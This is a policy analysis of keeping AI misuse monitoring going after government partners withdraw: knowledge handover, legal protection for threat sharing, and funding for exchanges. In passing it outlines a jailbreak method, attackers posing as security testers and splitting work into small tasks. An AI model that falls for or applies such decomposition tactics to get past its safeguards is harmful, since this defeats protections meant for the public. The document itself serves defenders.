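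- Contact lists by role, with a shared mailbox and two people on each side. Allott quotes a British civil servant whose work survived only because colleagues had a personal email address for its author. That was lucky, and a private mailbox is no place for threat intelligence.
- Cleared staff on both sides. The company needs at least two, ideally with clearances that don't depend on the same agency, and the partner needs somebody who understands the company's systems.
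- Exit interviews, held well before the last week and with the successor in the room. Good questions are which alarms the leaver ignores, whom she rings when she is unsure, and what she would look into if she had a free month.

Losing experienced staff seems to do more harm than skills fading from disuse, so paying a former investigator for a few days' advice is probably better value than another training course. Conflict-of-interest rules may limit what a former official can do for a company.

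The two sides can test the handover with a batch of old cases. A newcomer gets twenty closed files with the decisions removed and decides each case again. Where her decision differs from the original, the full file should explain the reason for the original one. If it doesn't, the file's author can add the reason before leaving.

### What secrecy forbids

Part of this procedure would be a crime with a nuclear partner. American law treats information about weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An NNSA physicist can't explain in an exit interview why a question alarmed her if the reason is classified, and the company can't keep notes of such an explanation on its own systems. A collection of harmless facts can also be secret, because the facts may reveal something when combined. A list of indicators with all the reasons attached may therefore need an official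 review even if every line is public.

An unclassified list of indicators avoids part of the problem because staff can use it to know what to look for without knowing why. The NNSA's list for Anthropic worked in roughly this way. But staff can't extend the list themselves. When users find a new tactic, or a new model is more capable, nobody at the company can work out which indicators are still valid.

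The partner can reduce this weakness before it leaves. It can give each indicator an expiry condition, such as "recheck if the model can carry out engineering calculations without help". It can also label more borderline examples, since a few hundred of them show where the boundary is when nobody is allowed to describe it. Outsiders could in principle infer the secret from enough examples, so the partner has to decide how many are safe to share.

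The government partner can also file the classified reasons for each indicator in its own archive, under the same reference numbers as the company's list. The nuclear laboratories are used to this sort of work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), for example, describes a division that preserves and protects knowledge for its weapons programmes. If the partnership resumes under different people, an official with a clearance could look up indicator 47 and find out what it was for.

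### Signs that the knowledge has gone

The most common sign of lost knowledge is probably that the same false alarms return. For example, reviewers spend a week working out why a new film about the atomic bomb triggers the classifier, when someone who left last year had already worked this out for the previous film.

Investigators may also mistake old cases for new ones. If a fraud ring that the company banned eighteen months ago returns with new accounts and nobody recognises its methods, investigators will give it a new name and count it again. This raises the count of campaigns, while weaker detection lowers it. A company that loses both its partner's tips and its experienced staff could therefore see a steady total and conclude that nothing has changed.

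The company can record how many false alarms match an explanation already on file and how many new cases its staff later merge with old ones. Both counts require someone to check the old files. AI tools have made this easy, but they can't find an explanation that nobody wrote down.

In other cases, as in Milwaukee, there is no one to answer questions. The company can log each question it sends the partner and how long the answer takes. Staff soon stop asking when nobody replies, so a log with no long waits may mean that the partner answers quickly or that people have given up. A test call to the partner every quarter would show which.

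## Keeping companies sharing when legal protection lapses

A company can stop sharing what it finds on its lawyers' advice, even if it still has all its records and contacts. Most sharing of misuse data in the United States is voluntary, though some state laws now require incident reports. The main legal protection for this sharing is the 2015 sharing law, which has lapsed twice since September 2025 and will expire again on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts.

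### What a company risks

If an AI company bans a hacker and sends his account details, conversations and a description of his methods to a competitor and the FBI, it runs at least four risks.

- The hacker may sue, and so may an innocent user whom the company mistook for one. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids a provider of communications services to reveal what its customers write, except with their consent, to protect its own property, or in an emergency that threatens life. The act is looser about account records, which a provider may give to another company more freely than to the government. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot conversation falls under the act, so a careful company would assume that it does.
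- Rivals who exchange information about customers invite antitrust claims. Swapping a malware sample is unlikely to bother anyone, but if several AI companies agree to refuse the same people, a banned customer could call it a boycott.
- Whatever the company sends to a federal agency becomes an agency record, and a journalist or a competitor can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets, but the agency decides what counts as one.
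- A regulator may read the tip as an admission that the company's safeguards failed.

According to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), companies that reported a weakness before 2015 also feared lawsuits from their own shareholders. To illustrate the harm of not sharing information, the article cites the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, which a financial industry group noticed hours before the government did but did not report directly to the relevant agencies. CNAS does not show that legal worries were the reason, and the group may have had a more ordinary one.

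### What the 2015 sharing law covers

The law authorises companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government, regardless of other laws. That wording removed the basis for privacy suits under the federal wiretapping and communications acts, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) adds that the law exempts the sharing it authorises from antitrust liability, and the shared information from federal and state disclosure rules. The law also limits how regulators may use that information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

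To be protected, a company must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The protection against lawsuits is strongest for material sent through the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels, so a company that emails an FBI agent instead may get less protection.

The definition of an indicator is a bigger problem for AI companies. The statute covers information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious network scanning, a way of defeating a security control, a software vulnerability, or the remote control of infected machines. The threat has to be an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a computer system or its data. Congress excluded actions that the First Amendment protects. It also excluded actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and AI companies ban many people for violations of that kind.

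The table applies this wording to the kinds of misuse that AI companies report. Courts have hardly tested the definition, so the table's answers are interpretations of the text.

| What the company wants to share | Does the 2015 sharing law protect it? |
|---|---|
| Malware, or web addresses used in an attack | Yes |
| Phishing emails that trick staff into giving up passwords | Yes |
| Romance or investment scams | Mostly no, because no computer system is under attack |
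| A trick that gets past an AI model's refusals | Doubtful, since a refusal protects the public more than it protects the computer |
| Signs of distillation by a rival developer | Doubtful |
| Questions about building a biological or nuclear weapon | No |
| Covert propaganda | No |

As for the row on weapons, a conversation about growing a pathogen doesn't become a cyber threat indicator just because the pathogen is dangerous. The law lets the government use an indicator to prevent a terrorist attack or the use of a weapon of mass destruction, but that provision covers what officials may do with an indicator once they have it.

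The law therefore clearly protects sharing about cyber operations, one of the seven areas in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, and about the parts of fraud and surveillance that involve breaking into someone's device. A lapse removes no protection for sharing about biological weapons or influence operations, because the law didn't cover them. People worried mainly about AI-assisted bioweapons need something from Congress other than a renewal of the law.

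Michael Daniel reads the definitions more generously. He runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat intelligence, and he told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the definitions already cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add distillation by name. He is probably right that a good lawyer could defend much of this sharing, but a company deciding at short notice whether to send a file wants to avoid needing a lawyer. The Department of Homeland Security's guidance on the law, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI, according to CNAS. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that GAO's experts said in November that uncertainty over liability is a main reason companies hesitate to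 share information about AI tools voluntarily.

### Two lapses and a row of short extensions

Congress put an end date on the law because members had serious concerns about its powers, mainly over privacy (Lawfare, 2025). Ten years later, inspectors general had found no sharing of personal information that violated the law, and most of Congress wanted to renew it. But it expired at the end of September 30, 2025.

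The first lapse lasted six weeks, until November 12, when the bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived the law. That extension ran out on January 30, 2026, and the law lapsed again until February 3. The next extension ran to September 30, and a stopgap funding bill in September extended it again to December 11.

*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the February extension was retroactive to September 30, 2025. Companies that had kept sharing through the autumn were therefore protected after the fact, but no company could have relied on that in October when deciding whether to keep sharing.

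The obstacle to a long renewal of the information sharing law is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He refuses to support one unless Congress also makes it illegal for officials to press social media companies to restrict speech. He objects in particular to what the agency CISA did about online posts during the Biden administration. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which is also abbreviated CISA. The Trump administration's cyber officials want a plain extension instead, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

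Only the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years. In November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House text. On December 8, House members introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government through March 19 and also extend the sharing law (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Paul's chairmanship ends when Democrats take over the Senate in January. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored a ten-year renewal without changes, so a long extension looks more likely in 2027 than at any time since the first lapse.

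### Did sharing fall?

Before and during the lapses, many people predicted that information sharing would fall. One congressional staffer quoted by CNAS expected "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction in cyber threat information flows". The Congressional Research Service warned that without the law's explicit permissions, companies might become less willing to share and the market for cybersecurity services might even collapse.

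The closest evidence to direct observation suggests a much milder effect than the 80 to 90 per cent forecast. In October 2026 Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing in the absence of a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. He is a good witness because he wants the law renewed and co-wrote the CNAS article that passed on the forecast. The Alliance's members, however, are security companies that joined in order to share, under an agreement that does not expire with the law. A hospital or an AI start-up would probably stop sooner. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, reported that around the first lapse some companies had said they would go on sharing and others had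 declined to answer.

None of these accounts includes a count of indicators before, during and after a lapse, and such a count would be hard to interpret. The first lapse began on the same day as the government shutdown, and CISA was short of staff and money all year, so a drop in traffic to and from the government could have had several causes. The second lapse lasted three days, two of them a weekend. The government's automated system would also be a poor measure of how much companies share, because it mostly distributes indicators that agencies supply.

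Data from the membership bodies that companies use to exchange threat intelligence, such as ISACs, could help show whether the lapse in legal protection or the government shutdown reduced sharing. A shutdown does not stop one bank from warning another, so if sharing between companies fell in October 2025 and recovered after November 12, the legal lapse is a likely reason. If only submissions to the government fell, the shutdown is the more likely cause.

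A count of shared indicators could also miss the most important loss, which is early, uncertain reports. During the first lapse, the law firm Goodwin (2025) advised companies to reconsider how much risk they would accept in sharing sensitive indicators, especially early or borderline ones. A company that followed this advice would still share confirmed malware but withhold its suspicions, so its total might hardly change. Because such suspicions often lead to the first discovery of a campaign, detection could still take longer.

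Overall, the evidence is against the collapse the staffer predicted, at least among established members, but a slower loss of newcomers and early warnings is still possible.

### CIPAC and its successor

Joint meetings between government and industry had separately lost their legal basis before the lapses, which affected written data. From 2006 the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let officials discuss threats in private with companies that run infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and hospitals. When a federal agency regularly meets the same outsiders to get their agreed advice, a 1972 law on advisory committees normally requires it to announce the meetings and open them to the public. The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) exempted CIPAC from that law and left each industry to run its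 own council.

The best-documented case of companies holding back for legal reasons began in March 2025, when Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended CIPAC. Oil and gas leaders refused to give the government the findings of a cyber working group and cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived on July 1, 2026, nearly 16 months later. Its meetings are also exempt from the open-meetings law, although CISA has to post the agendas. ANCHOR-CI adds councils for regions and for threats that affect several industries at once. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop article by a former CISA official, suggests AI threats as a possible subject. The CISA director now approves every member and can remove any of them. This could let an AI company join faster, but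 could also make its membership depend on its standing with the administration.

Observers disagree about whether ANCHOR preserves CIPAC's legal protections. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) concludes that it does. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quotes the security chief of the health industry's ISAC as saying that industry leaders had counted on them.

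CISA's description of CIPAC suggests that both accounts overstate the legal protection the old council gave companies. CISA (2024) explains the exemption from the open-meetings law at length but mentions no protection from lawsuits or antitrust claims. It also warns that the council's records were open to Freedom of Information requests, subject to the usual exemptions. The protection that companies remember probably came in large part from the 2015 sharing law, which was in force for about the last nine of CIPAC's 19 years. If so, ANCHOR gives companies closed meetings much like the old ones, and what they say there is better protected while the sharing law is in force.

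The loss of CIPAC mattered less to an AI company with a tip than to the pipeline operators. CISA's document says that meetings held only to brief people or pass on information were never CIPAC business, so the company could always phone in its tip. But between March 2025 and July 2026, it could not easily meet with its competitors and several agencies to work out joint advice on, for example, which signs of AI-assisted hacking everyone should look for.

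### When the government is afraid to share

Paul's amendment grew out of a dispute about tips going the other way, from the FBI to social media companies. Missouri and Louisiana brought Missouri v. Biden in 2022 with individual plaintiffs, including doctors who had criticised lockdowns and had their posts restricted by platforms. The plaintiffs argued that officials had coerced the platforms into doing what the First Amendment forbids the government to do itself.

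The plaintiffs had evidence for their argument. White House staff had sent angry messages to companies while the administration was publicly discussing those companies' legal immunity and market power. The FBI had made no such threats, but an agent testified that platforms removed about half of the election posts the bureau flagged. In September 2023, a federal appeals court held that requests from an agency with the power to investigate a company are hard to treat as mere suggestions. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave the plaintiffs' supporters more material in an August 2024 letter to Congress, in which he wrote that the administration had repeatedly pressured Meta over posts about COVID-19. He also wrote that, after an FBI warning about Russian disinformation, Meta had temporarily limited the spread of a newspaper story that turned out not to be part of any such campaign.

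The other side also had a good argument, because platforms had begun to restrict such posts before officials contacted them and had turned down many requests. The Supreme Court relied on this in June 2024, when it ruled 6–3 in Murthy v. Missouri that the plaintiffs could not trace their treatment to the officials. The majority did not decide whether the contacts amounted to coercion, but the three dissenters thought some plainly did.

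The effect on monitoring began long before that ruling. Meta wrote in its November 2023 threat report that the federal government had paused its sharing of information about foreign election interference in July, the month of the injunction. The FBI stopped sharing even though the judge's order expressly allowed officials to tell platforms about foreign attempts to influence elections and about threats to national security. The Supreme Court had already suspended the order when Meta published the report, but the pause continued.

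So agencies were more cautious than the injunction required, and they stayed cautious after it ended. Officials who may have to give evidence about every email have good reasons not to send any, even if a court order includes careful exceptions. A company that looks only at the ruling will overestimate how much help it will get.

Meta kept finding campaigns on its own. The same November report described three foreign networks that Meta had taken down, two from China and one from Russia. This supports the view that such a withdrawal is harmless, though Meta did not say how long the networks had run or what it might have found with the FBI's help.

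The tips resumed in 2024 under written rules. In July, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that neither the department nor the FBI had a specific policy on sharing such information with social media companies until early that year. Under the new procedure, the FBI needs strong evidence that a foreign actor is involved before it passes on a tip, and the company decides what to do. The Inspector General recommended that the department explain these safeguards to the public. If the FBI had written these rules in 2018, it would have had a better answer to the plaintiffs and might not have needed to stop sharing tips.

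The rules kept the programme going only briefly. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had handled much of this contact since 2017. In her memo, she cited more pressing priorities and the risk of further "weaponization". People who share the plaintiffs' view consider this a correction and would not count the lost tips as a harm.

An AI company differs slightly from a platform because it mostly handles private conversations instead of public posts. Coercion can still be an issue if officials ask it to ban someone for writing propaganda. If the company reads a user's conversations because the police asked it to, a court may also treat it as an agent of the police and throw out the evidence. Officials can avoid most of both problems by sharing facts without asking the company to do anything.

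### Tools that need no government

Companies can share information in several ways that do not depend on a law with an expiry date, but none of them fully replaces the legal protection.

The closest thing to a standing arrangement is the information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. The Forum announced it in March 2025, and all six of its member companies at the time signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers vulnerabilities such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats to frontier models, and worrying new capabilities. The Forum focuses on dangers to national security and public safety, so the agreement covers weapons cases that the 2015 law leaves out, but probably not romance scams. Developers outside the Forum have to get this information some other way.

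In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange signs of distillation by Chinese competitors, and that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting how much they shared. An agreement between companies can't remove that uncertainty because it binds only those who sign it. It can stop them from suing each other or passing material on, but it can't stop a banned user or a state attorney general from suing.

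In a joint policy statement in April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, because such information is usually technical and reveals nothing to competitors about prices or business plans. The statement predates the 2015 law and does not expire with it. However, it does not bind courts or stop private plaintiffs from suing. A list of customers suspected of distillation is also much more commercially sensitive than a malware sample. Companies can lower the risk by exchanging only facts and leaving each member to decide alone whom to ban.

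If a company's terms of service clearly tell customers that it may share details of accounts it bans for serious misuse, it can answer privacy claims by arguing that they consented. This does little to protect victims of stolen API keys, whose account details may end up in a competitor's files.

The safest thing to share is a description of a technique, without any user data. For example, "attackers pose as security testers and split the job into small tasks" identifies nobody. Once a company publishes the description, it is no longer confidential and rivals don't have to exchange it privately. Other companies can use it to build a classifier, but not to recognise the same group under new accounts. Publication can also take months, as it did after the September 2025 espionage campaign.

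### One case, with the law and without it

Suppose an AI company finds 30 accounts that belong to one group. The group has used the model to write phishing emails to a hospital chain's staff, fix the malware those emails carry, and write posts for fake local news pages that attack the hospitals' managers. One member has also asked detailed questions about producing a toxin. The company would separate the evidence on each activity before deciding what to share, because different considerations apply to each.

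| Part of the file | With the 2015 sharing law in force | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, web addresses, phishing text | To the hospitals, other AI companies, and the government through the Homeland Security channel | To the hospitals at once; to other companies under contract; to the government once lawyers accept the risk of disclosure |
| Email addresses and payment details of the accounts | The same recipients, but only details that help to identify the attack | To other companies under contract; to the government normally in answer to a subpoena |
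| How the group got past the model's safeguards | To Forum members, and later to the public | The same |
| Fake news pages | To the social network that hosts them | The same |
| Questions about the toxin | To the authorities if lives appear to be in danger; the pattern of questions, without names, to Forum members | The same |

The lapse changes only the top two rows. A company whose lawyers stop all sharing when the law expires would withhold three parts of the file that the law never covered. A company that believed the law protected the whole file would have been taking a risk even before it expired.

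The order of the steps matters as well.

1. Ask whether anyone is in immediate danger. If the toxin questions suggest that someone is about to be poisoned, the company can go to the authorities under the emergency exception, whether or not Congress has renewed anything.
2. Warn the hospitals the same day, with the malware and the phishing text. The legal risk of warning a victim is small, and delay does the most harm here.
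3. Take out personal information that the recipient does not need. The 2015 law requires this, and without the law it is the company's best defence.
4. Check the date, and write it on the record of each transfer. When the law lapses, it stops protecting new sharing, while what the company shared before remains protected. Indicators that are ready on December 10 should not wait until December 14.
5. Send the government facts, and leave out any question about whom to ban. The company should make that decision first and record its reasons, so that nobody can later claim that officials made it.
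6. Write down what the company held back, from whom, and on what legal ground.

A company can do much of this faster if it prepares while the law is in force. When the law first expired, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to review each of their data-sharing relationships to see which could continue. An AI company can do this review in advance, sign contracts with the partners whose files would otherwise stop, and agree with its lawyers on the borderline cases. If a few companies also published yearly totals from their records of what they held back, Congress would have a measurement of how much sharing a lapse prevents, instead of the staffer's guess it has now.

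## Choosing who hosts and pays for the replacement

Legal protection lets companies share what they find, but someone still has to run the exchange and pay its analysts. State and local governments in the United States faced this problem in 2025, when the federal government stopped paying for the service that warned them about hackers.

States, cities, school districts, police departments, hospitals and libraries exchange threat intelligence through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which is run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Federal money kept membership free for more than 20 years.

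### The MS-ISAC without federal money

In March 2025 CISA announced that it would cut $10 million from the service, which it said would remove redundancies. The Center kept the service running until the autumn at a cost of more than $1 million a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program* (2025). It introduced fees on June 23, after many states had already passed their budgets, since most begin their financial year on July 1. Federal support ended on September 30.

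On that day the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, including 23 states and territories, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). That is a loss of about 70 per cent. More than half of the remaining members are local bodies that belong only because 15 states bought memberships for everyone in their territory.

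States left for different reasons. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their access as a result. Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the money after reviewing its own cybersecurity programmes. Virginia stayed but scaled down its agreement, and Connecticut found the money but does not know whether it can do so again. John Gilligan, who heads the Center, called keeping almost half the states at such short notice a "huge success".

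The total could still rise or fall. States that were surprised by the fees in 2025 have since had time to budget for them. But the Center offered single organisations 18 months of membership for the price of 12 if they joined that autumn, so the first of these members won't have to decide whether to renew until spring 2027.

### What the two sides' numbers measure

CISA argues that it can help state and local governments directly. It offers them free vulnerability scans, phishing tests, regional advisers and regular briefings. SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025) quotes an outside expert who thought that coordinating this work suited the agency's mission. Taxpayers do not need to pay for two bodies to send the same warning to the same county. But CISA has since lost many of its own staff, which weakens its promise of direct help.

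The best support for the redundancy argument comes from the Center for Internet Security itself. Its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* describes the effect of the cuts on the Center's threat intelligence as "minimal overall". Analysts who reviewed the Center's data sources in 2024 had removed or restricted several, including some federal ones. Those federal sources supplied over 35 per cent of the data the Center took in, but on average less than 2 per cent of it was both unique and fit to share.

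These figures show that some federal feeds were redundant to the MS-ISAC, although CISA had claimed that the MS-ISAC was the redundant service. The Center says that most of the threat intelligence CISA sent to state and local governments came from MS-ISAC data. If so, CISA stopped paying for the source of the intelligence it now offers to deliver itself. Counting how many CISA alerts in 2024 began with an MS-ISAC report would settle the question.

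The Center also sells memberships, so it has a reason to tell customers that quality held up. Some of its evidence is sound. By its account, members had bought most of its 1,100 network sensors, and the number paid for with federal money had stayed at about 200 since 2021. The Center had also been adding other sources since late 2020, more than four years before the cut. The 18 per cent rise in sensor detections in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the Center credits better detection rules but attacks may have increased too.

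Mostly, though, the Center measured the information coming in, while the cut mainly reduced the number of organisations receiving it. An alert can be as good as before and still reach 13,000 fewer members. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026) reports that when war with Iran began, the MS-ISAC held a call on March 3, 2026, for nearly 3,700 participants. The next day, the Center took less than an hour to warn 57 organisations that they were possible targets. That is impressive for a service that had recently lost its main funder and some of its staff, but these figures don't show how many possible targets had left and received no warning.

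The membership count, by contrast, probably exaggerates the loss. Joining was free, and some members must have done little more than sign up. About 7,500 organisations subscribed to the Center's live feeds of indicators, compared with 18,574 members. Around May 2026, the Center began removing members that had not paid, starting with those that used few of its services. The amount of data it collected had fallen only slightly by June, but most of the removals had not yet happened.

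Neither side has measured the key outcome, whether attackers now stay hidden longer in places that withdrew. Kentucky's local governments would be a poor test, but Washington's would be a fairly good one because they lost access through a budget deficit, not because anyone thought the warnings were useless.

For AI, the parallel holds best for small developers. Google can easily afford a membership fee, but a start-up with 20 staff may struggle to pay, as a rural county might. An AI exchange funded only by fees would therefore probably lose the companies with the worst monitoring. A hacker banned by the large companies could then move to one that had left the exchange.

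### Three other ways to pay

The financial industry's equivalent, the FS-ISAC, shows that fees can work. Banks and other financial firms founded it in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up such a body. Members pay dues that rise with the size of the firm. The group noticed the ILOVEYOU virus before the government did. It has had some public help. The Treasury paid about $2 million in the early 2000s to extend it to smaller institutions, and in 2014 bank regulators recommended that the firms they supervise take part. But it does not need an annual appropriation, so no agency can close it by cancelling a contract.

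Banks pay to detect fraud because it costs them money directly. Most misuse of AI hurts somebody other than the AI company, such as a hospital whose staff receive phishing emails, so the company has less reason to pay to detect it. The exception is distillation, which hurts the developers themselves, and some of them are reportedly already working together to detect it. An industry body left to itself will probably do its best work on the threats that hurt its members.

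The CVE catalogue has the opposite arrangement, with one government paying for something the whole world uses. The catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a vendor and a hospital know they mean the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, runs it for CISA. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. By then some board members had announced a CVE Foundation, which they hoped would take over the catalogue with money from several sources. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May, though it had planned this before MITRE's warning. In September CISA argued that the catalogue should stay in public hands because private owners would have conflicts of interest.

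The catalogue continued after the extension ran out in March 2026, and in July SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) still listed it among the federal databases. Possible successors now exist, but the catalogue apparently still depends on the same government. Moving it would be hard even with plenty of money, because it is useful only if everyone uses the same numbers. AI companies could avoid this problem by agreeing early on a common format for indicators that any host could use.

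After the cuts at the CDC, states took over some of its work. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025, several north-eastern states formed a similar group, and 15 governors launched the Governors Public Health Alliance in October. These groups could start within weeks because each state already had a staffed health department. Much of their early work was on vaccine recommendations, which any state can issue.

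Surveillance is harder for such a group because viruses spread beyond its member states. All 15 governors were Democrats, so most Republican states were outside the alliance from the start. State health departments also get much of their money from federal grants, so the government that withdrew can still put financial pressure on the replacement. A university programme such as BEACON can collect reports from anywhere, but it can't require a laboratory to answer its questions.

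### What Washington has built and proposed

The executive order of June 2, 2026, directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. It launched on July 14 as Gold Eagle. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle relies on the government's existing authorities and resources. That helped it open quickly, but the order provided no new money and made everything in it subject to appropriations.

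Reports of flaws arrive through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, said the institute's coordination centre did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. She also thought the Treasury lacked the trust that software vendors have built with other agencies over decades, and pointed out that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target. Others saw value in the government telling people which flaws to fix first, since it knows more about what foreign hackers target.

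Gold Eagle also has a legal weakness. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 sharing law, The Record reported. If Congress lets that law lapse again, a company that turned to Gold Eagle after another partner withdrew could lose much of the benefit.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that favours decentralised management of the internet, argues that clearinghouses of this kind are the wrong tool because they don't deliver anything useful in time. Its main evidence is the Department of Homeland Security's automated system for sharing indicators. Participation fell 65 per cent from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. One private platform supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection. Many recipients ignored the federal feeds because the indicators came without the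 context needed to act on them. The group would rather AI companies gave their best models directly to defenders, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, so that each defender can find and patch its own flaws.

The participation figures are damaging, and the Center's finding that less than 2 per cent of some federal data was unique and shareable supports them. However, the figures cover one automated feed, and they measure how many organisations used it, not how late its warnings came. The Project also calls the legal obstacles to sharing a myth, which is hard to reconcile with oil and gas leaders withholding a working group's findings from the government in 2025. Its alternative, a decentralised market, suits software flaws because every company wants its own systems patched. No company has the same interest in catching a stranger who is asking about toxins, and the market can't supply dangerous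 knowledge that is secret.

An AI-ISAC would come closer to misuse monitoring. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber office to set one up. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among agencies with several options and no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wanted to get it right so that industry would not feel it needed to build "a separate, parallel group". He also wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already do, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

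Both concerns are sensible, but the AI-ISAC still seems not to have opened 17 months after the plan. In November the White House task force was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). An ISAC is one of the usual places to send such reports.

Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to direct the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, offers the most detailed plan for handling secrets. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center that would start with biological risks and expand to chemical, nuclear and other risks. Cleared staff from companies and agencies would work in the same secure rooms, where they would test models against classified threat information and help companies design classifiers.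 Companies would share suspicious patterns, prompts and outputs, but not identifiable user logs.

Security clearances take a long time and go only to US citizens, so Hersman expects a small core of cleared experts. Other people would be briefed once on a particular secret, or receive "tear line" reports, which are versions that people without a clearance can read. She also wants firewalls to stop regulators and police from using what companies share to punish them. That protection would encourage companies to share more. The firewalls would be hard to maintain, since a report that someone is trying to make a pathogen is useful mainly if the police can act on it.

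A national security memorandum of June 5 gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to draw up partnership plans, and Hersman hoped that officials would include the centre in them. The task force that the president announced in October covers biosecurity, so the idea may return there. Other proposals would put the hub in an existing office. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, working with CAISI.

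The events of June 2026 may make companies less willing to work with any federal host. The order of June 2 barred agencies from using it as a basis for licensing AI models. Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, over a safeguard bypass that Anthropic considered narrow. Anthropic restored both on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks the episode left little trust on either side. Companies may now hesitate to tell a federal office about the next weakness they find. The damage may be limited, though, since SC Media reported two weeks later that Anthropic was expected to take part in Gold Eagle.

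### Hosts outside the US government

The Frontier Model Forum already gives its members a private channel. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia, announced plans for another, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Telecommunications companies set up a private ISAC in June, amid uncertainty about the federal programmes. It began with eight members, and its organisers admit that it won't be fully effective until more companies join (TeleInfoToday, 2026). Bodies like these can start quickly because their members already know each other, but for the same reason they tend to start without smaller companies.

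A nonprofit host can take members that a club of large companies would leave out. The Frontier Security Institute, an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, presents itself as a clearinghouse between AI developers and the government. It would combine findings that the developers can't legally exchange themselves, but so far it has no record of doing so. Nonprofits also need funders, and in this field the obvious ones are AI companies. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, which operates the MS-ISAC, announced a cyber defence pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments (Center for Internet Security (2026)). The pilot may well help them, but the partnership would be awkward if the Center for Internet Security ever had to warn its members about a weakness in OpenAI's models.

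Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest foreign candidate. It is a government body with far more money than CAISI, it tests models from the leading American companies, and it can draw on British intelligence. An American president can't close it, but the British government can, and it is unlikely to want a quarrel with Washington over a company that Washington has blacklisted. The two countries exchange nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement, but Britain could not give American secrets to an AI company without American consent. Hersman would link her centre to the British institute but considers a fully joint body too complex and slow to negotiate.

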